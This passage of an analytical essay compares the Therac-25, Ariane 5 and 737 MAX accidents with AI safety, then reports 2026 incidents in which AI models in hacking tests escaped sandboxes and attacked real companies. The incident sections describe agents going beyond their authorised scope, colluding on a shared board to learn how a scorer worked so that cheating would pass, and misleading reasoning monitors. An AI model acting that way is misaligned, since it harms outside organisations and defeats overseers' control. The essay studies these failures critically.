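The highest figure cited comes from Ladkin, who wrote in 1998 that requirements errors cause over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems. He made the claim in a parenthesis, attributing it to "a JPL study that has become folklore" and to a second source that he qualified with "I believe". The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran the Voyager and Galileo missions, so he may have meant Lutz's work, but the summary of her paper contains no such number. Johnson and Holloway quote Ladkin's remark, and later use a similar 90 per cent claim as an example of a sweeping generalisation.

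They collected three other figures:

| Study | What it counted | Share from requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive | Incidents with industrial control systems | 40 per cent |
| Vinter | Over 1,000 bug reports from seven projects | 24 per cent |
| Beizer | Over 16,000 bug reports from US government projects | 8 per cent |

In the Health and Safety Executive's review, faulty requirements caused about four times as many incidents as software bugs, which supports the direction of Leveson's claim. But bugs still caused 11 per cent of the incidents and hardware failures caused 26 per cent, so the review gives little support to the view that component failure has become a minor cause.

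Johnson and Holloway doubt that US government projects were three times better at requirements than Vinter's companies. They attribute the gap to the categories, because Beizer sorted bugs under several dozen headings and Vinter under nine. Terms also vary between authors. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, an article for safety engineers, academics generally use "design fault" for mistakes made at any stage from requirements to maintenance.

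They think hindsight adds a further bias. After an accident, people can always say that the requirements were missing something, because the engineers would have prevented the accident if they had known about the problem. No evidence could then count against the claim.

Their example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in its right engine after leaving Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. Both channels of the engine's electronic controller had shut down. In one, some unused memory had changed from ones to zeros and failed a check. In the other, solder joints had cracked. An analyst could call filling the unused memory with ones a requirements error, because nobody had allowed for that kind of change, and the manufacturer did later fill it with zeros. But 20 days after the first incident, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power too, and this time the joints had cracked in both channels.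 The two channels used the same type of resistor pack, which heating and cooling strained in the same way. Fixing only the requirements error would have left that weakness in place.

### Which accidents the claim covers

Leveson bases her generalisation largely on accident reports, but in her own study of spacecraft losses she observed that several reports blamed the software without investigating how it was developed. Such reports give little basis for deciding whether the requirements or the code were at fault.

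The two decades that her paper on cars refers to probably include the Therac-25, which she treats as an exception. Of the three cases, the two decades before her 2020 column include only the 737 MAX. Either way, the generalisation can't show that the Therac-25's software met its requirements. It does fit Ariane 5, but Flight 501 is one of the cases it is meant to summarise, so it can't also serve as independent support.

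### Better requirements or better organisations

Drawing on Leveson's claim, Daniels and Tudor wrote that MCAS had implemented its requirements correctly and that engineers should therefore concentrate on writing better ones. They recommended formal methods, which express requirements in a mathematical language so that software tools can check whether they are complete and consistent.

The FAA's list supports the first part of this. Boeing had to change the rules that MCAS followed, and repairing the code to match the old rules would have achieved nothing. The second part is weaker. A tool can find a contradiction between two written rules, but it can't account for the possibility that a sensor is wrong by 21 degrees unless somebody specifies it. Leveson similarly says in the column that egdaylight quotes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

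Appicharla rejects the conclusion for three reasons. He says that Daniels leaves out the poor management decisions that came before the crashes, that people who draw lessons from accidents are prone to bias, and that companies are also prone to bias when they estimate the probability of an unsafe outcome. He concedes in a footnote that the first objection is to Daniels's earlier article, since the paper with Tudor is mainly about whether anyone can measure software reliability.

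His first objection has some force, because a better notation would not have changed the decisions behind Boeing's bad requirement. The company had classified an unwanted activation as a major hazard and had never simulated a false sensor reading. But his approach is harder to turn into a list of repairs, because an investigator can find poor decisions in any large organisation after a crash and still has to say which to change and how.

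None of the FAA's seven remedies concerns Boeing's management, though the list was only meant to make the aircraft safe to fly again. US agencies commissioned separate studies of how they had certified the aircraft. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board came closer to what Appicharla wants. In its last recommendation, it called for closer cooperation between the partners, with "clear cut authority and responsibility".

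## What the three accidents can teach about AI systems

After the three accidents, engineers corrected a radiotherapy machine, a rocket and an airliner. Writers on AI safety hope to apply lessons from these accidents, or Leveson's ideas about accidents, to AI. The main component in most of the systems they discuss is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, not from rules a programmer wrote. The model usually works alongside ordinary parts, such as a user interface and filters that block certain answers, and people who act on its output.

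Three claims are stated or implied in this literature: a model that does what it was asked can still be involved in a disaster, the model's own properties therefore matter little, and the main danger lies in badly stated objectives. The accidents are good evidence only for the first.

### Which accidents AI writers cite

Roel Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, has done much to bring Leveson's ideas into AI. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) turns seven lessons from her *Engineering a Safer World* into advice for people who build and govern AI. One lesson is that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, which he supports with Leveson's generalisation about flawed requirements. Of the three accidents, he discusses only the 737 MAX, as an example of bad safety culture. He writes, loosely, that something went wrong with "the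 aircraft calibration algorithm", but MCAS did not calibrate anything, and the miscalibrated part in the Lion Air crash was a sensor.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list six lessons that they think AI developers have failed to learn from earlier disasters. They use the Therac-25 as an example of overconfidence and blame operators and regulators for assessing the risk poorly, though AECL itself told hospitals that its machine could not have caused the injuries. They use the 737 MAX to illustrate business incentives, and Chernobyl and cybersecurity incidents to illustrate that safe components do not make a safe system.

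Perrow is also credited with the idea that components can cause a disaster while all of them operate correctly, but that idea is Leveson's. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) lists both Perrow and Leveson as sources. Its section *Organizational Risks* uses Chernobyl and Challenger as examples of catastrophe without malice, though Perrow counted neither as a system accident.

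Some writing about MCAS does claim that the software met its requirements. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) says the system "performed as designed" and attributes the problem to its flawed design and integration, which is close to what Daniels says.

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) presents the MCAS crashes as a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It fairly criticises MCAS for depending on one sensor, but its criticism that MCAS had "No Adaptive Learning" is odd. MCAS followed fixed rules, and a version that changed its behaviour in service would have been harder to certify and might have learned the wrong thing from a bad sensor. The paper's advice that people should be able to intervene without resistance is much more relevant, because MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots let go of the trim switches.

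Some writers explain accidents as coding errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, compares possible AI accidents with the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which it attributes to a single missing hyphen.

### Leveson's method applied to AI

Other researchers leave the famous accidents aside and apply Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, which she built on her accident model. An analyst works through four steps:

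1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to which process and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI model.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous if the controller does not give it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
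4. Work out why each of these might happen.

MCAS's one important command is to turn the stabiliser so that the nose goes down. That command is harmful when the angle of attack is normal, and an analyst who asks why MCAS might give it then will soon think of a false sensor reading. Asking how long the command might continue will also lead the analyst to the repeated activations. These answers are easy to find now because everyone knows what happened.

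In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on an AI company's use of its own model. He concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and that a system can become unsafe while its processes operate as designed. The evidence is modest because he used one example and compared his analysis with a safety argument that was only a sketch. He also says that other systematic methods might find the same causes. The most concrete result he cites comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of an online service. Google judged that fixing the defects they found, if done early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

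In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a similar setting. They decided against fault trees, one of several older methods they considered, because a fault tree traces bad outcomes to the failures of individual parts. They present their approach as a complement to model testing. They also concede that analysts have to decide where a system ends and who counts as a controller, and that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. The sceptic's argument about levels therefore applies to STPA too.

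The three accidents give less reason to abandon the older methods than one might expect. All three safety teams had found the danger but misjudged it. A method that finds more hazards would have helped them only if it also made somebody check the assumptions behind that judgment. STPA may do this to some extent, because in its last step analysts ask whether a controller's picture of the process rests on invalid or outdated assumptions, which would have been a good question to ask about Ariane 5.

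### A model that does what it was asked

According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), surrounding conditions can lead to an unsafe command and a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly. Dobbe's later work gives the example of a facial recognition system that accurately and reliably identifies people for someone who wants to persecute them.

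A part that follows its instructions can contribute to a disaster, even if other parts of the system fail, so the bad sensors on the 737 MAX do not count against this claim. MCAS is the best example among the three accidents because it followed its detailed rules while it pushed both aircraft towards the ground. Ariane 5's inertial units are nearly as good an example. The Therac-25 is not an example, because its program did not do what its programmer intended.

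"What it was asked" has to mean the literal instructions, though, because MCAS failed when judged by its purpose. The same ambiguity affects AI models, which often take their instructions in ordinary language. Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to get rid of every error message in a program, and it deletes the code that reports errors. It has followed the literal instruction, but anyone could see that the user wanted something else. If a developer defends the assistant by saying that it did what it was asked, the user can fairly reply that understanding requests was its job.

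### How much the model itself matters

It would go too far to conclude that the model hardly matters and only the system around it does, though some titles and slogans suggest this. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is best known for its title.

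The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. A phishing email, for example, can look just like an honest one because the malicious part is the linked web page, which the model writing the email never sees. So the model can't refuse to help with phishing unless it refuses to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, and that they do not consider testing or aligning models useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or in how people use it, and that blanket statements do not help anyone decide where a precaution belongs.

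Writers who draw on Leveson disagree about whether a good component is necessary for safety. Dobbe holds that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary. He points out that airlines can fly safely with AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because pilots receive fresh measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes. Kroll and colleagues agree that good test results for a model do not establish safety, but they call them necessary for responsible design. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) takes a middle position, describing work on the model as important but not sufficient.

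The Therac-20's interlocks kept the missed-edit defect from hurting anyone, so Dobbe is right that a system can be safe with an unreliable program in it. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes a tool that compares simplified mathematical models of machines by how far operators can depart from the expected steps before something dangerous happens. The tool rated the Therac-20 as strictly more robust than the Therac-25. But when the researchers corrected the race condition in the Therac-25's software and ran the comparison again, the two machines came out equal.

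In that mathematical model, a correct program protected patients as well as an interlock did. An interlock would still be better protection in a hospital, because a real program may have undiscovered defects that the model can't include. But the result does show that in the machine with no other protection, patients' safety depended entirely on the quality of the component.

The sensors on the 737 MAX also suggest that component quality matters. Only Ariane 5, whose hardware was sound, gives some support to the idea that it doesn't. All three accidents are consistent with the claim that testing one component cannot show a system to be safe, which is what most of the AI writers say.

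A component may also matter more in some AI systems than it did in these machines. Engineers could protect the Therac-25's patients with a simple circuit because there was one beam to block. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, may have thousands of possible actions, and an interlock that stops only the harmful ones is much harder to build. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives a different reason to put safety inside the agent. An agent that modifies itself to perform better, which the Therac-25 did not do, may lose its capacity to learn, and people could then no longer correct it. This argument is theoretical, but if it is right, rules about what the agent may do today would not be enough.

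### Badly stated objectives

In machine learning, an objective is usually a number that training pushes up or down. If the number is a poor stand-in for what people want, the model gets better at the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate health care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend much less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it.

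Readers could easily mistake the three accidents for early cases of this problem, especially if they have just read Leveson's generalisation about requirements in Dobbe's chapter. The word "specification" adds to the confusion, because safety engineers use it for everything a part has to do, including the inputs it must accept and what it should do after an error, while AI researchers often use it for the objective.

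None of the three machines was given a wrong objective. The Ariane partners wanted attitude and velocity data, Boeing wanted the nose lowered at a high angle of attack, and AECL's programmer wanted the machine to respond to edits. These were all sensible aims. If "objective" included everything the designers should have thought of, such as flying on any trajectory, then every design mistake would count as a badly stated objective, just as every accident can look like a requirements error in hindsight.

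Researchers who classify AI failures also treat wrong objectives as one kind of failure among several. CSET's *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes failures of robustness, specification and assurance. Roughly, a system can break down in unfamiliar conditions, pursue the wrong objective, or behave in ways that people cannot adequately monitor. The false readings on the 737 MAX and the new trajectory of Ariane 5 have at least as much to do with robustness as with specification. The Therac-25 recorded too little data for anyone to explain three of its overdoses, which is a problem of assurance.

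Dobbe has a different criticism of objectives, which fits the accidents better. He says a single objective lumps many dangerous situations together without specifying any of them. AECL never wrote down the rule that the beam and the turntable must match. The machine has to meet that condition every time, and it makes no sense to trade it for a better score elsewhere.

If badly stated objectives contributed to one of the accidents, they were probably the objectives of people. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. Engineers can learn from what the company rewarded, but this will teach them little about how to train a model.

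### Three accidents and three AI problems

Each accident resembles a familiar problem in AI, and for each there was a feasible test that would probably have exposed the danger.

| Accident | Similar problem in AI | Test that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | A hidden defect that only rare timing triggers | Let experienced operators correct entries at full speed |
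| Ariane 5 | Reuse outside the tested conditions | Run the old unit's software on the new trajectory |
| 737 MAX | Trust in one unchecked input | Give MCAS a false angle in the simulator |

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the Therac-25 in which an operator chooses a mode, confirms it, fires the beam and finishes. If the operator follows this order, the modelled machine never fires X-rays with the turntable in the wrong place. It also stays safe under seven departures from the order, including repeated presses of the enter key, but not when the operator goes back and selects the mode again. A tester who tried only those seven departures would have had good reason to trust the machine. AI models can likewise pass many tests and then fail on an unusual input.

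The comparison is weaker for repairs. Once Hager could produce Malfunction 54 at will, AECL's engineers could look for the faulty instructions and correct them. A trained model has no such instructions, so its developers can train it further on the bad case, but they may not know whether they have removed the defect or only that example of it. Also, no operator at Tyler was looking for a fatal sequence of keystrokes, whereas many people look for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, so a trigger that is rare in ordinary use may not stay rare.

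Machine-learning researchers call Ariane's problem distribution shift, meaning that a model receives data unlike its training data. The inertial unit's weak point was a single known limit, 32,767, which someone could have compared with the new trajectory in an afternoon, but a model has no list of limits to check. A model also gives less warning, because Ariane's computer detected that the number did not fit, while a language model outside its competence will often produce a fluent wrong answer.

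Developers sometimes use one copy of a model to check the work of another, but the copies may share blind spots, much as Ariane's back-up inertial unit shared the main unit's fault. The two inertial units were bound to stop together, whereas two copies of a language model are less certain to fail together because they can work from different instructions and may judge the same text differently.

MCAS acted on the reading of one sensor, much as an AI agent may act on one web page or document, and both can do harm because nothing checks the input first. Checking is harder for the agent. A second sensor measures the same angle of attack independently, but an agent trying to confirm a statement may find ten pages that all copied it from the same place. The false sensor readings were also accidental, while people who attack AI systems deliberately plant text that a model will mistake for an instruction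 (prompt injection) and can adapt when developers add a check. The same remedy can still help in both cases, since MCAS could safely have done nothing when the sensors disagreed, and an agent can often stop and ask a person.

Each of these matches is based on one feature of an accident, and other features could be chosen. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) treats the Therac-25 as a case of assumptions carried over from the Therac-20. The older machine had seemed to work without trouble, so people thought its software had no faults and assumed that the hardware would catch any exception and shut the machine down. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing cited the successful use of MCAS on the KC-46 military tanker as sufficient evidence for regulators, although the airliner's version differed in important ways.

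In all three accidents, people relied on another machine's good record. This may be the most useful lesson for AI developers, because companies train general-purpose models in the hope that others will build many products on them. The supplier of Ariane's inertial units could have received the trajectory if the partners had chosen to provide it, but nobody can give a company that sells access to a language model a complete description of the model's future uses.

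### Models without a full specification

One of the three questions about an accident is whether any part departed from its written specification. A trained model may have no specification that covers more than a fraction of what it can do. Kroll and colleagues say that many developers have abandoned requirements engineering, the work of finding out and recording what a program must do, because they assume that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. In Dobbe's view, a model's requirements have to come from the system that uses it, so nobody can make claims about the safety of a model without a context. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine-learning products, explains reliability in terms of whether a component performs as specified, so even reliability is hard to define without a specification.

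The Therac-25 had the same gap, but its code still shows much of what the programmer intended. A trained model contains no such code. Its developers leave other evidence of what they meant it to do, such as the rules they publish for its behaviour, the examples they train it on and the tests they run before release. This evidence is enough to answer many questions about their intentions, although the documents may conflict.

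An investigator with an incomplete specification can sometimes establish that a model failed in Leveson's sense, but can hardly ever establish that it did not. If a company states that its agent must never delete files outside a given folder, and the agent deletes one, the agent has departed from its specification, however little else the document covers. But nobody can show that a model met a complete specification if none exists. By Jaffe's test, such a document would have to distinguish the wanted model from every unwanted one, for any text a user might type.

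The organisations around a model can also lack a specification. Carlucci and colleagues compared AI companies' public safety documents and found that some important duties, such as restricting a risky deployment, had no named person or group to carry them out. They add that companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so publicly.

### For and against the labels

The best reason to talk about component interaction accidents in AI is that a model is easy to test by itself. Developers can run a standard set of questions, called a benchmark, and publish the score. Kroll and colleagues complain that people then treat the score as a measure of safety. Fillingham, in *Why failure-based thinking is not enough for AI safety*, accepts that it is reasonable to begin by asking what happens when the model gets something wrong, but he thinks this question leaves out some of the most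 serious risks. Someone who understands Leveson's distinction will also ask what the model is connected to, who acts on its answers, and what each part assumes about the others. Ariane 5's inertial unit, for example, was unsuited to that rocket, and environmental tests of the unit could not have revealed this.

The first argument against the labels concerns how people use them after an accident. Saying that MCAS "performed as designed" sounds like clearing it of blame, and an AI company that would prefer not to look closely at its model could say the same about the model. The label can also shift blame onto the wrong people. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who absorb the blame when the technical parts worked as intended. Leveson counts people as components and does not want to blame them, but a reader who hears that no machine failed may conclude that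 the pilot failed.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Maas that AI systems are prone to Perrow's normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have competing goals and race against each other. A policymaker who reads that AI is prone to "system accidents" needs to know whether the term is meant in Perrow's sense or Leveson's. Leveson would recommend better analysis and control, but on Perrow's view the sensible response may be to keep AI out of some systems altogether.

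Finally, a general label can draw attention away from details that matter. People investigating a misbehaving model will often need the patience that Hager showed at Tyler, and they are less likely to show it if they have already decided that the whole system is at fault.

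## AI incidents of 2026 put to the same questions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had to investigate their own models in the summer of 2026. Between 21 July and 5 August, each company disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations.

All three were testing how well the models could hack, which developers measure before a release to choose suitable safeguards. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise runs in a sandbox, an environment that should have no open connection to the internet. Developers turn off the filters that stop customers from hacking with the model, because the filters would distort the measurement, so the sandbox is almost the only barrier left.

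The companies explained the break-ins differently. Meta blamed a testing partner's mistake, and OpenAI said its models had acted against the goals of their tasks. Anthropic first gave an explanation like Meta's but later moved closer to OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three incidents, which the company found by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. The security company Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

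In one exercise, Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database of its live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its practice target, searched for it online and broke into an unrelated company's systems, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

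The models had permission to attack, since that was the exercise. Anthropic had not told them which systems were off limits.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that a model in a supposed simulation could reasonably mistake a real server for part of the exercise, because test designers deliberately add realistic details.

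By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment. In a fuller assessment, it withdrew the July wording. It had inferred what the models believed from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and it now thought this was a mistake. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

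The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1 per cent that way. Anthropic then edited the record of the run and restarted the model partway through. At one point, adding signs of the real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only telling the model outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the program by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

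Other experiments suggest that the models' surroundings affected their behaviour. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. However, the research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had praised in July, may have been luck. In reruns from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

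Anthropic was studying its own models and relied on other models to grade much of the material. But the second verdict is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company than the first. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular draws a different conclusion from the case of the mistaken website. It blames an internet connection that it left on unintentionally and human error in choosing the name. It does not think the incident reveals "anything particularly notable about the capabilities or behavior of any specific AI model", because the site had such poor security that most leading models could have broken in. The poor security explains why the attack succeeded, but not why a model attacked the site at all. Irregular says the great majority of runs in the same exercise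 stayed inside the simulation, so whether the attack happened depended on the particular run or model as well as on the open connection.

Irregular also says that it gave the models the internal addresses where they would find the target and never told them to go outside. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody set limits on where to look.

No account of these incidents mentions broken hardware, which answers the first of the three questions. On the second, the sandbox may not have departed from any written specification. The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access, so they had probably not written it down clearly, and Irregular now plans a better process for documenting each exercise. The models did not depart from their prompts.

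Under both verdicts, the models departed from what Anthropic intended, since nobody wanted them to attack real companies. The verdicts disagree about the cause. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the cause in the July account was an external fault, the false statement about internet access, much as a false sensor reading was the external fault for MCAS. The later account adds an internal fault in the models. Anthropic's reports on earlier models had already described milder forms of both behaviours as problems, so the later account does not rest only on hindsight.

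### Meta's brief account

The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed that organisation's internal systems.

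Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". She explained that the model had instructions to hack something and hit a real company instead of a test target. The model therefore departed from its purpose, but it is unknown whether it also departed from its written instructions or carried on despite signs that the target was real. In Anthropic's case, those were the facts that changed the company's mind about its own models.

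Irregular says that every disclosure after 30 July concerns the same underlying issue, and that models from several customers were involved. Meta's model may well have attacked the same website as Opus 4.7. When models from different companies make the same mistake in the same exercise, the exercise may be at fault, but the models may also share a weakness if their developers train them in similar ways, much as Ariane 5's two inertial units ran the same program.

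In a letter about the incident, US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and pressed for federal testing standards. She did not dispute Meta's label of misconfiguration but rejected it as an excuse.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It had given the agents no internet access and meant each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

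This time the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that the sandbox relied on, not through a connection someone had left open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) classifies their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

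In its technical report, OpenAI blames an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that their cheating would pass. Many agents already had the right answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

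Some agents wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF [Hugging Face]". It paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents that joined realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and did so because they thought it would help the group.

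The agents therefore departed from what OpenAI meant them to do, and from the access limits it had set, which are a kind of written specification. The sandbox and some of the people around it did not do their jobs either. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs.

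The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and had to let the company remove confidential information. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their findings about the agents are therefore fairly well supported, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself, because the investigation did not cover the company's response.

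| Developer | Part | Departed from written specification? | Departed from what it was meant to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sandbox | Unclear, as the companies misunderstood each other | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude models | Not from their prompts, which set no limits | Yes |
| Meta | Sandbox | Unclear | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sandbox | Probably, as it let agents reach the internet | Yes |
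| OpenAI | Agents | Yes, if access limits count as a specification | Yes |

### "Misconfiguration" and "specification error"

Specification error was a real cause of the Ariane 5 accident, because the partners had left the new trajectory out of the requirements. Misconfiguration was likewise a real cause of Anthropic's incidents. The company believes that none of them would have happened in a properly sealed sandbox. But a misconfigured sandbox differs from what its designers wanted, so it is more like the Therac-25's coding errors than a wrong requirement.

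The prompts are a better parallel to the missing trajectory. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access but did not require them to stay off the internet. That description of their surroundings became useless once it was false, whereas a requirement would still have applied when the sandbox leaked. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and to list the permitted targets.

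Such a correction is less reliable in a model than in a conventional program, which follows a new rule every time. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 during reruns to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

Le Lann defended Ariane's software by arguing that the rocket would have crashed even with a chip in its place. Anthropic was able to test this kind of substitution by swapping models. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested carried out the attack,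 but a version Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs.

The substitutions changed the outcome, so the model was part of the cause in a way that, by Le Lann's argument, Ariane's conversion routine was not. The percentages are less reliable, because in the copy of the Mythos 5 incident the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

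"Misconfiguration" therefore explains the Claude incidents less well than "specification error" explained Ariane 5. The inertial units did what their written requirements demanded, and a different unit built to the same requirements would probably have done the same. The Claude models' prompts neither demanded nor ruled out an attack on a real company, and different models behaved differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still said that the model had simply believed a false statement about its environment, which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just withdrawn.

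### Findings about the model itself

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so no misconfiguration was to blame in this case.

A developer can also judge a model before any outsider is harmed. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This finding concerns a component, the model, and OpenAI responded by withholding it. Meta's explanation, by contrast, concerns a sandbox setting that can be changed without changing the model.

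A model's test results also depend on the test conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise systems outside its task. The rate fell to less than a hundredth when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and harness that its customers use. The lower rate is a result of the model, instructions and harness together. Someone deciding whether the model is safe to release needs that rate, but someone running tests with the safeguards off needs the higher one.

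### What the companies changed

In July, when Anthropic classified its incidents as mainly operational, most of its planned changes concerned monitoring, testing partners and the security of test environments, though it also said that Mythos 5's behaviour called for more training. After it changed the classification, it emphasised the model much more, arguing that Claude should behave properly even when other protections fail.

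| Company | Changes to models and training | Changes around the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expanding training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible; fixing or removing training exercises that reward cheating; testing for biased reasoning and recklessness before release | Monitors that block escape attempts as they happen; stronger sandboxes; rules requiring partners to state the scope and check that every exercise is solvable |
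| OpenAI | Training agents to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions; locking away the research model | Stronger sandboxes; monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models in training and tests that involve tools; clearer rules about who can stop a run |
| Irregular | Does not apply | Disabling the exercise; more human review of runs; checking fictional names repeatedly against real websites |

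OpenAI also paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested the new safeguards. Meta said it was investigating.

Anthropic and OpenAI reached different first verdicts but ended up with similar lists. Both now treat impossible tasks as a hazard, and neither still relies on a single barrier. Anthropic admits it had depended largely on the environment's configuration, which made the sandbox a single point of failure.

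Some of the new barriers depend on the model they are meant to check. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read an agent's reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When Anthropic ran a similar monitor over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results. The same reasoning had misled both the model and the monitor, much as one sensor on the 737 MAX both set off MCAS and gave the pilots false alarms.
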